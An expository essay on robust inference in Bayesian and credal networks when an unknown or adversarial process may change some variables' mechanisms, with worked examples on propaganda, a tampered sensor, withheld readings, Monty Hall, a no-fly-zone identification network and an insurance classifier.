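# Bayesian network inference when an unknown or adversarial process may intervene on the variables

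## Bayesian networks, interventions and sets of distributions

A Bayesian network is a compact way of writing down a joint probability distribution over several variables. One part of it is a directed acyclic graph: the variables, joined by arrows that never lead round in a circle. The variables with an arrow into X are the parents of X. The other part is a set of tables, one per variable, with one row for every combination of values that the variable's parents can take. Each row gives the probabilities of the variable's own values in that situation. To get the probability of a complete assignment of values, one multiplies the matching entries:

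P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values that the assignment gives to the parents of Xᵢ.

People build such networks to answer queries. The answer to a marginal query is the probability of an event with nothing else known, computed by summing the joint probabilities of all assignments in which the event happens. The answer to a conditional query is the probability of an event given some observation, computed by dividing one marginal probability by another. Either answer is a single number whose accuracy depends on the tables. The tables may no longer be accurate, because an opponent or an unmodelled process may have changed how some of the variables get their values.

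*Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020) draws a graph from a declassified 1951 American intelligence estimate of the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia. In the graph, a decision to invade (D) leads to a rise in propaganda (R) and an attack (A), among other things. The example here keeps only these three variables and uses invented probabilities. Moscow decides to invade with probability 0.2. If it does, propaganda rises with probability 0.9 and an attack occurs with probability 0.9. If it does not, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05. The marginal probability of an attack is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Given a rise in propaganda, it is 0.174 / 0.42, or about 0.41.

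### Observing and intervening

The probability of an attack rises from 22% to 41% because propaganda is evidence about Moscow's decision, and the decision affects whether an attack occurs. Suppose instead that a forger in a third country floods the region with leaflets regardless of what Moscow has decided. Propaganda increases just as before, but the increase is not evidence about the decision, so the probability of an attack stays at 22%.

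The forger has intervened by changing the mechanism that sets R. In the network, this means replacing the table for R and leaving all the other tables as they were. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) defines interventions in general this way. On the interventionist view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a suitably exogenous causal process with no essential link to human action, so a sensor drifting out of calibration counts as an intervention, just as sabotage does.

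This use of the graph requires stronger assumptions than ordinary inference. The chain R → D → A, with suitable tables, has the same joint distribution as the graph in which D points to both R and A, so it gives the same answer to every marginal and conditional query. Under the chain, however, leaflets would influence the decision, and the forger would raise the probability of an attack to 41%. Observational data on the three variables cannot distinguish the two graphs. The graph must therefore be a causal Bayesian network. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) states that in such a network, intervening on a variable cannot affect anything causally upstream of it. Every bound on the effect of an unknown intervention rests on the assumption that the graph is causal in this sense.

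### What the intervener can see

The simplest intervention, called atomic and written do(X = x), fixes the variable X at the value x. A slightly more general kind draws the value from a fixed distribution. X has no parents after either intervention, under the definitions in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024).

*Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) considers two broader classes of intervention. A parametric intervention replaces the entries of a variable's conditional probability table but keeps its parents. A structural intervention may also change the parents. A "context function" assigns each affected variable its new parents, and the resulting graph must be acyclic. The modeller specifies W, the set of intervenable variables, whose mechanisms the unknown process might change.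 The intervention set contains all networks that an allowed intervention on W could produce.

(The vocabulary is a trap for anyone reading across the literature. Some authors call the do-type intervention "structural", a usage that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) traces to Eberhardt and Scheines. Here the word has only the sense that Wang and colleagues give it.)

These classes differ in the information available to the intervener at the moment of acting. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) builds this into its notation, which records the variables that the new mechanism reads; for a hard intervention that set is empty. How much the difference matters shows up once somebody relies on the network to act. Imagine an analyst with a crude decision rule, meaning a fixed function from what she observes to a prediction: she forecasts an attack exactly when propaganda rises. She is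 wrong whenever R and A differ. Write r₁ for the probability that propaganda rises when Moscow has decided to invade, and r₀ for the same probability when it has not. Her error rate works out at

error = 0.22 − 0.16 r₁ + 0.72 r₀,

which is 29.2% with the original table (r₁ = 0.9, r₀ = 0.3). If somebody else may control propaganda, the error depends on what that person knows.

| Intervention on R | What the intervener sees | Possible error rate |
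|---|---|---|
| Atomic, or a draw from a fixed distribution | nothing | 22% to 78% |
| Parametric | the decision D | 6% to 94% |
| Structural, with A as an added parent | the decision and the attack | 0% to 100% |

A blind intervener must use the same probability in both rows, r₁ = r₀, and the worst he can do is keep propaganda permanently high. An intervener who knows the decision can keep propaganda low before an invasion and high otherwise, which sets r₁ = 0 and r₀ = 1. One who also knows whether the attack will go ahead can make the analyst wrong every time. The structural case needs an arrow from A to R, which is admissible only because R does not influence A. The acyclicity condition rules out interveners who react to the consequences of their own actions.

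### Why report the lowest and the highest answer

A learned table describes a mechanism as it was when the data were collected. If the mechanism changes, the table is out of date, and more data from before the change will not correct it. Inference is possible only because not everything changes at once. Wang and colleagues invoke the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that mechanisms carry no information about one another and do not influence one another, so when some change, the others tend to stay the same. This justifies keeping the learned tables for variables outside W. It is a substantive assumption about the world, and if a process intervenes unnoticed on a variable outside W, every bound computed without that intervention is invalid.

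If the analyst knew the new table for R, she would put it in and run the query again. Without it, she could place a prior over the possible interventions and report the expected answer, but for a process that nobody has modelled, she has no past cases on which to base the prior. If the prior treats the tables of different variables as independent, the expected answer to a marginal query equals the answer from one network whose tables hold the prior means, so she is again using a single table for R, but one she has made up. For example, a uniform prior over r₁ and r₀ gives an error rate of exactly 50%, although she has no reason to choose that rate over any other.

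*Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) makes the same point with an older puzzle. A king pardons each of three prisoners independently with probability 1/2, and it turns out that exactly one will be executed. A guard who knows which one tells the first prisoner that the second will go free. The puzzle is whether the first prisoner should revise his chance of execution, which was 1/3. If the second and third prisoners will both go free, the guard could have named either, and the puzzle doesn't specify how he chooses. Let d be the probability that he names the second in that case. The first prisoner's chance of execution is then d / (1 + d). The textbook answer of 1/3 assumes d = 1/2. Without an assumption about how the guard chooses, the chance can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

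An adversary makes the problem with averaging worse. If the propagandist learns the analyst's rule before he acts, the probability of each intervention depends on the rule, and a prior fixed in advance ignores that dependence. The analyst can put her beliefs about the adversary's aims and knowledge into the prior, as a thoroughgoing Bayesian would insist, but if she believes that he sees the rule, wants her to fail and is competent, the prior concentrates on the worst intervention and the average becomes the worst case. To report the lowest and highest answers over the whole intervention set, she only has to judge which interventions are possible, not how likely each one is. Wang and colleagues define their interventional robustness problem this way, as the largest probability that an event (say, a false negative) can reach over an intervention set.

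This approach can reasonably be criticised as far too cautious. A range of 0% to 100% gives no guidance, and a policy designed for the worst possible propagandist may be a poor one when most propagandists make little effort or do not exist. The upper end of the range is not a forecast, and a reader who treats it as one will spend too much on defence.

The range is wide because the modeller has said little about the process, and she can usually say more. She may know which variables it can reach. If it can tamper only with propaganda, the marginal probability of an attack stays at 22%. She may know what it can see, which accounts for the whole difference between 78% and 100% in the table above. She may also know how often it acts. If audits show that outsiders control propaganda in at most one case in twenty, and that they see the decision when they do, the error rate lies between about 28.0%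 and 32.4%, even if all those outsiders are as hostile as possible. That range is usable, and it rests on a frequency that somebody could check. But narrowing the set without evidence, because the range looks embarrassingly wide, amounts to making up a prior again.

### Credal sets and credal networks

A list of intervenable variables cannot express restrictions such as "at most one case in twenty", but the theory of imprecise probability has had a way to express them since about 1990. A credal set is a set of probability distributions for a variable, any of which may be the true one. The lower probability of an event is its smallest probability across the set, and the upper probability is its largest (strictly, the infimum and supremum). The analysts who wrote the 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and when asked what they meant in numbers, they gave odds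 from 20/80 to 80/20. Mauá and Cozman note that this range describes a credal set in which the probability of an attack lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A vacuous credal set contains every distribution over the variable's values and expresses complete ignorance.

A credal network keeps the graph of a Bayesian network but replaces each row of each table with a credal set. Choosing one distribution from every set gives an ordinary Bayesian network, and varying the choices gives a family of joint distributions, the credal family. In the standard version, the choice for one row doesn't restrict the choice for any other, so knowing the true distribution in one row tells us nothing about the others. Mauá and Cozman call the resulting family the complete extension. Its convex hull, which adds all mixtures of its members, is the strong extension. They prove that this is the largest set of joint distributions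 that respects both the local credal sets and the independences in the graph, in the sense of independence appropriate to such sets. The probability a mixture gives an event always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities given by its components, so the two extensions give the same bounds on marginal queries.

A credal network on the original graph lets the rows for R vary independently, so it does not fit the blind forger, who must use the same probability whether or not Moscow has decided to invade. Deleting the arrow from D to R fixes this, because R then has only one row and a vacuous set describes him exactly.

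Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, show that intervention sets are a special case of credal families. For parametric interventions on a set of variables W, the corresponding credal family gives every row of the tables for W the vacuous credal set, which permits any distribution, and gives every other row a set containing only its original distribution. This family equals the set of networks that parametric interventions on W can produce, because both consist of all networks that differ from the original only in the tables for W.

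Structural interventions need a bigger graph. Wijk and colleagues fix an ordering of the variables that agrees with the arrows, add the arrows that the context function allows, and copy each old credal set to all the new rows that the extra parents create. Vacuous sets stay vacuous and single distributions stay single, so the earlier argument still holds on the enlarged graph. However, the context function of Wang and colleagues replaces a variable's parents, and so can remove some, whereas the enrichment of Wijk and colleagues only adds arrows. When an intervener can no longer observe an old parent, the enriched network still contains everything he could do, since a table's probabilities need not depend on every parent, but it also contains tables that he could not have produced. Its range is therefore an outer bound, which contains the true range and may be wider. Removing the lost arrow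 before filling in the vacuous sets makes the two ranges equal.

### Why deterministic interventions are enough

An intervention set on even one variable contains infinitely many tables, since each row can be any distribution. But checking finitely many of them is enough to bound a marginal query.

Take an event e and write P(e) as a sum, over all complete assignments in which e happens, of products of table entries. An assignment gives each variable one value and its parents one combination of values, so every product contains exactly one entry from the table of an intervenable variable W. Now hold all rows in the network fixed except one, the row of W for the parent values u. Some products contain an entry of this row, each of them once. The rest do not involve it. Hence

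P(e) = c + Σ θ(w | u) · c(w), summed over the values w of W,

where θ(w | u) are the entries of the row, and c and the numbers c(w) depend only on the other rows. The entries are non-negative and add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average of the c(w), and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. Move all the weight in the row to a value w with the largest c(w), and P(e) either rises or stays put. Then do the same for the next row, and so on until every row of every intervenable variable puts probability 1 on a single value. If the starting point was a best possible intervention, the end point is equally good, and it is deterministic. For the minimum one moves the weight to the smallest c(w) instead.

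The distributions over k values form a simplex with k corners, and a linear function on a simplex takes its maximum at a corner. Wang and colleagues derive the result from the multilinearity of the network's polynomial, that is, its linearity in each row separately. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) describes a stochastic policy as a random process that enforces do(X = x) with some probability that depends on what the policy observes. An intervener who wants to make one fixed event as likely as possible gains nothing from randomizing, because he can do at least as well by always choosing the best value of X given what he observes, which makes his strategy a deterministic function of his observations.

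A propagandist who sees D has four such functions. The analyst's error rate is 78% if the propagandist always makes noise, 22% if they never do, 6% if they do so only before an invasion, and 94% if they do so only when there is no invasion. The lowest and highest of these rates are the ends of the parametric range in the table, so finding the range takes no search over intermediate probabilities.

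The extremes occur at deterministic tables, but the argument gives no quick way to find them. A variable with k values and m rows has kᵐ deterministic tables, and with several intervenable variables these counts multiply. Improving one row at a time does not always find an extreme, because the c(w) for one variable depend on the rows chosen for the others. The search can stop at a combination of tables that no single-row change improves, even though changing several rows together would. This is why there is interest in algorithms that bound the range without enumerating the tables.

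The same reasoning applies to credal sets that are not vacuous, as long as each is closed and convex. The extreme points of each set replace the corners of the simplex, and the query reaches its minimum and maximum at combinations of one extreme point from each set. Mauá and Cozman prove this for conditional queries as well, which need an extra step because they are ratios rather than linear functions. In one of their small networks, three rows have intervals as credal sets and a fourth has an exact value, so eight combinations suffice. The extreme distributions no longer have to be deterministic. For example, if the propagandist can shift each row of the original table by at most 0.1, the analyst's error is highest at r₁ = 0.8 and r₀ = 0.4, where it is 38%, and lowest at r₁ = 1 and r₀ = 0.2, where it is 20.4%.

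An intervention set could not have expressed that last restriction. It treats each mechanism as either exactly known or wholly unknown, which Wijk and colleagues give as their reason for moving to credal sets. Tables learned from data are uncertain within some margin even without an intervention, and the margin may be wider for rare combinations of parent values because they have fewer cases. A credal network can combine exact rows, intervals and vacuous sets. Cozman and Mauá do something similar with the prisoners, leaving the guard's habits wholly unknown and letting each prisoner's probability of execution lie anywhere between 19/40 and 21/40 instead of fixing it at 1/2. This raises the upper probability that the first prisoner dies from 1/2 to 441/802, or about 0.55, but nearly all of the width of the probability interval still comes from not knowing the guard's habits.

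## Two sensors, one of which may be tampered with

A machine has a fault, F, with probability 0.1. Two sensors, A and B, monitor it. Each sounds an alarm with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.1 if there is none. Their errors are independent given F, so the network has two arrows, F → A and F → B. Somebody may have tampered with B, the only intervenable variable. Now A sounds an alarm and B does not, and the operator wants to know the probability of a fault.

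Write s₁ for the probability that B is silent when there is a fault, and s₀ for the probability that it is silent when there is none. The joint probability of a fault and these two readings is 0.1 × 0.9 × s₁. Without a fault it is 0.9 × 0.1 × s₀. The numbers in front are equal and cancel, which leaves

P(F | A alarms, B silent) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₀).

A's alarm has brought the odds to even, and everything else depends on B's table.

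| What may have happened to B | s₁ | s₀ | P(F given A alarms, B silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| An arbitrary table replaces B's own, with weight at most 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| Someone blind to F always sets B | equal to s₀ | equal to s₁ | 0.5 |
| An arbitrary table replaces B's own | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In the second row, B works normally at least nine times in ten, and otherwise a tamperer who sees F controls it. The interval is lopsided because B is rarely silent during a fault, so the tamperer can raise the probability of silence from 0.1 to 0.19 but can lower it only to 0.09. For a general weight ε, the interval runs from 0.1(1 − ε) to 0.1 + 0.9ε. If the tamperer cannot see F, the interval shrinks to between 0.10 and 0.17.

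Without evidence from B, the probability of a fault is the same in every row. F is not downstream of B, so P(F) stays at 0.1 and P(F | A alarms) stays at 0.5 whatever anyone does to B. Tampering with B changes only what we can infer from its reading.

### Two shutdown rules

The operator may prefer to fix a decision rule in advance. She could shut the machine down only if both sensors alarm, if either does, or whenever A does, regardless of B. A missed fault here means a fault without a shutdown, and a false alarm means a shutdown without a fault. The probability of each is a marginal query, so its worst case occurs at a deterministic table for B.

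| Shut down if | Missed faults: B sound | Missed faults: worst case | False alarms: B sound | False alarms: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both alarm | 0.019 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| either alarms | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.171 | 0.9 |
| A alarms | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Under the first rule, the operator does not shut the machine down if B is silent, so a tamperer can make the operator miss every fault by silencing B. The tamperer can cause a false alarm only when A also errs, so the false alarm rate never exceeds A's. Under the second rule, the tamperer can shut down a healthy machine at any time but cannot hide a fault that A has detected.

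A blind tamperer can also reach each of these worst cases. Missed faults depend only on the fault row of B's table, and false alarms only on the no-fault row, so jamming B in one position is enough to reach either worst case. But he cannot reach both at once. Under the first rule, a permanently silent B hides every fault but also prevents every false alarm.

Suppose a missed fault is four times as bad as a false alarm, with loss measured in units of one false alarm. If B is sound, the rule that requires both alarms has an expected loss of 0.085, against 0.13 for following A alone. If B is hostile and sees F, the expected loss of the two-alarm rule rises to 0.49, while that of A alone stays at 0.13. The two rules have equal expected loss when the probability that B is hostile is one in nine. Below that probability, the operator does better using B despite some distrust, which is the practical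 meaning of the second row of the earlier table.

### Applying Bayes' rule to a whole family

Conditional queries are ratios, P(F, e) / P(e), where e is the evidence. To bound one over a credal family, apply Bayes' rule to every member of the family and take the lowest and highest result. Peter Walley's generalised Bayes rule gets the lower end from an equation instead. The lower posterior probability is the number μ for which

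min [P(F, e) − μ P(e)] = 0,

with the minimum taken over the family. In the two-sensor example the expression in brackets is 0.09 × [(1 − μ)s₁ − μs₀]. With tampering of weight at most 0.1 it is smallest at s₁ = 0.09 and s₀ = 0.91, and there it equals zero when μ = 0.09, as in the table. The gain is that for any fixed μ the expression is linear in each row, so the earlier argument about extreme points applies to it, and a computer can home in on μ by trial and error.

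The equation determines μ only if every member gives e a positive probability. That condition fails when the table for B is arbitrary, because a tamperer may ensure that B is never silent. The usual remedy is to drop the members that give e zero probability and condition the rest. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014) call this regular extension in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*. Here the remedy gives the whole interval from 0 to 1.

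### Dilation

Before the operator looks at B, A's alarm gives her a fault probability of exactly 0.5. With an arbitrary table for B, this widens to the interval from 0 to 1 once she reads B, whether B is silent or alarming. She can therefore predict that reading B will make her answer less precise, even without knowing what B will show.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, investigate when this happens. An observation dilates the probability of an event if every value it might take lowers the event's lower probability and raises its upper probability. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with Ramsey and Good's familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before making a final decision.

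In Walley's example, a fair coin is tossed twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The probability that the second toss lands heads is 1/2 before the first toss, but once the first result is known, it can be anything from 0 to 1, whichever side came up.

One possible table makes B alarm exactly when there is a fault, so silence rules a fault out. Another makes B alarm exactly when there is no fault, so silence proves a fault. Under either table, the operator would learn from B whether there is a fault, and the two possible posteriors, 0 and 1, average to 0.5. No member of the family has become vaguer. But she doesn't know which member is correct, and this affects her answer only once she looks at B.

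Dilation therefore occurs only if B may depend on F strongly enough that its reading could count either for or against F. A blind tamperer causes no dilation, since the probability of F stays at 0.5. Tampering of small weight causes none either, because B's alarm still raises the probability of F and its silence still lowers it. Given A's alarm, B's silence gives an interval with upper end 0.1 + 0.9ε, and B's alarm gives one with lower end 0.9 − 0.9ε. Both intervals extend to either side of 0.5 only when ε, the probability that B is under hostile control, exceeds 4/9.

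Other updating rules behave differently. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) gives an example in which Dempster's rule, an older method for combining evidence, leaves the prior interval unchanged. But it also warns that a rule that always narrows the interval, whatever one learns, should be just as unsettling as one that always widens it.

### Whether to update on B or ignore it

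On a morning when A is silent, the probability of a fault is 0.01 / 0.82, or about 1.2%. The operator suspects that B's table is arbitrary, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. If she ignores B and keeps the machine running, she is wrong 1.2% of the time, whatever the tamperer has done. If she conditions on B, the probability of a fault could be anything from 0 to 1. Tossing a coin then has the best worst case, and she is wrong half the time.

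Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, prove that the first policy, ignoring B, is optimal by the minimax criterion, which ranks decision rules by their worst expected loss. Their result assumes that the set contains every joint distribution with the known probability of the event, and that the loss depends only on the event and the action. Both assumptions hold here once A's reading is known. The tamperer can choose a table that makes B pure noise, and no use of B can beat ignoring it against that table. Ignoring B has the same expected loss against every table, so no rule has a better worst case. Their example is a doctor choosing between treatments for flu and tuberculosis, who knows that the patient's address may be correlated with the disease but has no idea how.

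Researchers disagree about what the gap between the two policies shows. Teddy Seidenfeld observed that an operator who conditions first and then applies minimax would pay a small fee to have B's display switched off. He took this as evidence against deciding that way, and as a problem for minimax reasoning in general, since the minimax choice before the observation differs from the one after it. Thomas Augustin thought there were sound arguments for both policies. Grünwald and Halpern prefer the rule fixed in advance, and add that an operator who ignores B cannot be overconfident, because the loss she expects is the loss she will have.

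Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, explain the gap by when the adversary chooses. A bookie selects a distribution from the set and gains whatever the agent loses. If he must select it before the reading appears, the agent's best reply is the rule fixed in advance, both before and after she sees the reading. If he selects it after the reading appears, her best reply is to condition on the reading. Neither game contains an inconsistency, because the bookie has different information in each. In the second game, the reading can help the bookie more than it helps the agent, so seeing it can leave her worse off.

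A saboteur who rewires a sensor is playing the first game, because he does the wiring before the sensor produces any reading. That favours ignoring B. But suppose he controls B on many machines, with B truthful on some and inverted on others, and chooses which machine to bring to the operator after he has seen the readings. He then controls the fault rate among the cases she sees, so she can no longer rely on the 1.2% figure. She has to allow for any probability between 0 and 1, as the dilated interval shows.

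Walley gives another argument for conditioning. He calls one decision rule at least as good as another only if its expected loss is no higher under every distribution in the set. This leaves many pairs of rules unranked, and Grünwald and Halpern report that conditioning is the only correct way to update by this standard. An operator who follows Walley reads the interval from 0 to 1 as "undetermined" and need not toss a coin. I think the interval correctly describes what B's silence shows, and much of the trouble with dilation comes from using minimax to force a single decision out of it.

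The case for ignoring B also weakens quickly as the operator learns more. If she knows B's table, ignoring B wastes information. For cases in between, Grünwald and Halpern give a sufficient condition for ignoring the reading to be minimax optimal: for every probability that the set allows the event to have, the set must contain a distribution that gives the event that probability and makes the reading independent of it. After A has alarmed, the two-sensor example first meets this condition at ε = 4/9, which is also where dilation begins. The result fails if the loss from a mistake depends on the reading. In one of their examples, the loss doubles when the reading was misleading, and for an event with probability near one half the optimal rule is to go against the reading two times out of three.

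She could instead try to learn B's new table from logged cases. Grünwald and Halpern work out an example with two equally likely outcomes, where one mistake carries 1.4 times the loss of the other and the reading is pure noise. After four cases, a Bayesian who started from a uniform prior has an expected loss about 14% higher than someone who ignores the reading. But if the reading tracks the outcome perfectly, four cases are enough for the Bayesian to predict correctly, while the person who ignores it is wrong half the time. So she has a reason to log cases and learn from them if she cares about how much she could lose by ignoring a good reading, as well as about the worst outcome.

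### When a reading is withheld

Now suppose that B is sound but its reading never arrives. A alarms, and B's place on the display is blank. Let m₁ be the probability that an alarm from B goes missing and m₀ the probability that a silence does. If the loss depends on nothing but the reading, then

P(F | A alarms, B missing) = (0.9 m₁ + 0.1 m₀) / (m₁ + m₀).

If m₁ = m₀, the reading is "missing at random", and the answer is 0.5, the same as without B. If nothing is known about m₁ and m₀, the answer lies between 0.1, which the operator would get from a silence, and 0.9, which the operator would get from an alarm. Someone who suppresses B's honest reading can therefore do less damage than someone who rewrites B's table. If neither kind of reading is more than twice as likely to go missing as the other, the answer lies between 0.37 and 0.63. If whoever withholds the reading can see the fault itself,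 the range is again 0 to 1.

Most software assumes that missing values are missing at random. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, show how misleading this assumption can be, using the example of a perfect medical test for a disease that 1% of people have. When the test result is missing, the standard calculation returns a 99% probability of no disease. But perhaps the result goes missing only when it is positive, in which case the patient is certainly ill. Unless one knows why the result is missing, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Glenn Shafer had argued in 1985 that correct updating requires knowing the protocol, his term for the process that turns a complete observation into an incomplete one. He conceded, as Zaffalon (2014) recalls in *Updating with incomplete observations*, that "we do not always have protocols in practical problems".

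The conservative updating rule that came out of this work handles a missing value by trying every value it could have had. For each completion, it computes the posterior probability in the ordinary way, and it reports the lowest and the highest. This is safe, but it treats every gap as suspicious, including gaps with an innocent explanation. Zaffalon and Miranda's conservative inference rule separates the two:

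1. Divide the observed variables into those whose gaps have an unknown cause and those whose gaps are random.
2. List the completions of the suspicious gaps that are consistent with whatever partial information there is, leaving out any that the model gives probability zero.
3. For each completion, compute the posterior in the usual way, summing over the random gaps.
4. Report the minimum and maximum.

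The rule assumes that the two processes don't interact.

Zaffalon and Miranda illustrate the rule with a well-known artificial network for chest complaints. A patient is short of breath and has no sign of bronchitis. A junior doctor noted that the patient either has recently been to Asia or smokes, but not both, and did not note which. Nobody has taken an X-ray, which is an innocent gap. If the patient is the traveller, the probability of cancer is 0.052 and that of tuberculosis is 0.258. If the patient is the smoker, cancer has probability 0.423 and tuberculosis 0.042. The rule therefore leaves the diagnosis open, and the senior doctor calls the patient back to ask. The patient turns out to be the traveller, and after an abnormal X-ray the probability of tuberculosis is 0.754.

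Had she assumed randomness, she would have started with 0.418 for cancer, skipped the question about Asia as not worth asking, and ordered the X-ray, which would have raised cancer to 0.859. The story is persuasive, but its ending is chosen to suit the rule. The figure under randomness is so close to the smoker's because few people in the model have been to Asia. The network's tables imply that, for tuberculosis to be the more likely diagnosis before the X-ray, non-smoking travellers would have to be nearly 130 times as likely as smokers who stayed at home to end up with such a vague record. The rule treats both completions equally, however far-fetched the required explanation. A doctor who could believe a factor of ten at most should state that as a bound, which would give her a much narrower range.

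### Monty Hall

Coarsening at random is sometimes impossible. It is the counterpart of missing at random for "coarse" data, which give a set of possible values instead of a single value. Suppose a contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows a goat. The contestant has learnt only that the car is behind door 1 or door 2. Coarsening at random requires the host to be equally likely to open door 3 in either case. He must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so he would also have to open it every time the car is behind door 1. But he must open door 2 if the car is behind door 3, so by the same argument he would have to open door 2 every time the car is behind door 1, and he cannot do both.

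*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) describes a case with the same obstacle. The observer of a die roll is told either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, and nothing else. If the die is fair and a coin flip decides which set to announce after a 3 or a 4, an observer who hears {1, 2, 3, 4} should assign a probability of 1/3 to the result 1, but naive conditioning gives 1/4.

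Let q be the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. The probability that the first choice was right is then q / (1 + q), as for the guard and the three prisoners, so the probability that the car is behind door 2 is between 1/2 and 1. Switching never lowers the contestant's chance of winning and raises it unless q = 1, so the contestant can decide without knowing q.

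The example also shows why it matters to model what one knows. Trying both completions, car behind door 1 and car behind door 2, would give the useless range from 0 to 1. The conservative inference rule does not apply here, because it requires that no fact force the observation, and a car behind door 2 forces the host to open door 3. De Cooman and Zaffalon build what is known about the host into the set of possible mechanisms, which removes the apparent paradox.

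### Missing values as interventions

The framework of unknown interventions covers withheld readings. We can add a variable M, a child of B, that records whether B's reading arrived, and give M vacuous credal sets. Conditioning on "missing" then gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Antonucci (2008) establishes a general equivalence of this sort between credal networks and Bayesian networks with observations missing for unknown reasons, which lets algorithms for credal networks compute the conservative inference rule.

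Zaffalon and Miranda report that applying the rule to Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them. Updating credal networks is NP-hard even on polytrees, graphs with at most one path between any two variables, where ordinary Bayesian updating is easy. The older rule, which treats every missing value as suspicious, can be applied exactly to classification in linear time on polytrees.

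### Identifying intruders in a no-fly zone

An early application had to deal with unreliable sensors, missing readings and a possible adversary. The Swiss Air Force protects conferences, dams and nuclear plants with temporary no-fly zones, and when a civil aircraft enters one, officers have to work out why it is there. *Credal networks for military identification problems* (Antonucci, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2007) presents a credal network built with military experts for this task. The query variable has four values: a renegade who means to use the aircraft as a weapon, a provocateur, a pilot who has strayed in by mistake, and an aircraft in trouble. Nine other variables describe how the aircraft flies and how it responds to contact.

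For most of these variables, several sensors report on the same hidden quantity, as A and B do on the fault. The intruder can influence how well the sensors work, because some cover only low altitudes, others perform poorly there, and the pilot chooses the aircraft's altitude. The network also includes "missing" as a possible reading. A missing transponder code probably means that someone has switched the transponder off. The experts could assign probabilities to that, so they did not have to treat the missing code as either random or wholly unexplained.

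The paper defends wide intervals with a two-sensor example of its own. Both states of the hidden quantity are equally likely, and each sensor is right with a probability between 1 − ε and 1. With ε = 0.1, if the sensors agree, the state they report has a probability of at least 0.988. If they disagree, the probability of either state can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Antonucci and colleagues consider this correct because disagreement should leave one ignorant, whereas a precise model would give something near 50/50, which expresses indifference. They call this dilation, though loosely, since agreement makes the answer sharper.

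I find the example less convincing than it looks. The interval is 0 to 1 for every positive ε because the credal sets allow either sensor to be infallible, and an infallible sensor's reading must be correct. If each sensor errs at least 1% of the time, the interval narrows to 0.08 to 0.92. That is still wide, but the original interval is completely uninformative only because the credal sets allow error rates of zero.

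The reported test is a single simulated scenario in which a provocateur flies a helicopter very low near an Alpine dam without emitting an identification code, with no interceptors present. With equal prior probabilities, the network gave a renegade an upper probability of zero and ruled out a stray pilot, but could not distinguish between a provocateur and an aircraft in trouble. When the team assumed better height sensors, the network correctly identified the provocateur. The calculation took a few seconds and used an approximate algorithm, so the intervals are not guaranteed bounds.

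One would want many more scenarios, and a comparison with an ordinary Bayesian network, before relying on this. The zero for the renegade is especially suspect. In an exact calculation from equal priors, an upper probability of zero can come only from zeros in the tables, and the experts did enter zeros for combinations they thought impossible. If any of these zeros rules out behaviour that an aircraft is capable of but that the experts assumed a terrorist would avoid, an attacker who learns of it can fly that way, and no further evidence will raise the probability of an attack above zero.

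## A car insurer whose customers adapt to its classifier

The two-sensor example had only one intervenable variable, with two rows in its table, so trying four deterministic tables was enough to find the worst case. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the worst case for networks with dozens of variables and for decision rules learned from data. Their case study is a car insurer that wants to predict whether the medical cost of a claim will be above or below a thousand. The insurer knows each customer's age, driving history, and make and model of car. It fits a naive Bayes classifier to past records and uses the predictions to set premiums. This classifier treats the features as independent of one another once the cost class is known.

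Customers react to premiums. They may hide past crashes or buy a different car, and their car's cushioning (the protection it gives in a crash) may get better or worse. The past records, however, come from customers who had no reason to adapt to this classifier. For example, once there is a discount for taking a driving class, more risk-seeking drivers take the class, so having taken it is weaker evidence of caution.

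Wang and colleagues model the world outside the classifier with a well-known test network that Binder and colleagues published in 1997. It has 27 variables describing drivers, cars, accidents and costs, and the classifier uses three of them. Cushioning is another variable in the network, but the company does not observe it.

### The decision rule as a node

Adding the prediction to the network as a new variable, Ŷ, lets us reason about the classifier and the world together. The parents of Ŷ are the features that the classifier uses. For each combination of feature values, its table gives probability 1 to the classifier's output and 0 to every other output. The result is called the augmented network. This method works for any classifier with discrete features and a discrete output, however it was trained, because only the mapping from features to predictions matters.

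In the augmented network, a measure of performance is the probability of an event. A false negative is the event that Ŷ is "low cost" while the true cost is high. The interventional robustness problem is to compute

IntRob(I, e) = max P_N′(e), over all networks N′ in the intervention set I,

where e is the bad event. A yes-or-no version asks whether this maximum exceeds a tolerance ε that the company has chosen. The table for Ŷ stays fixed throughout, since the company controls its own rule.

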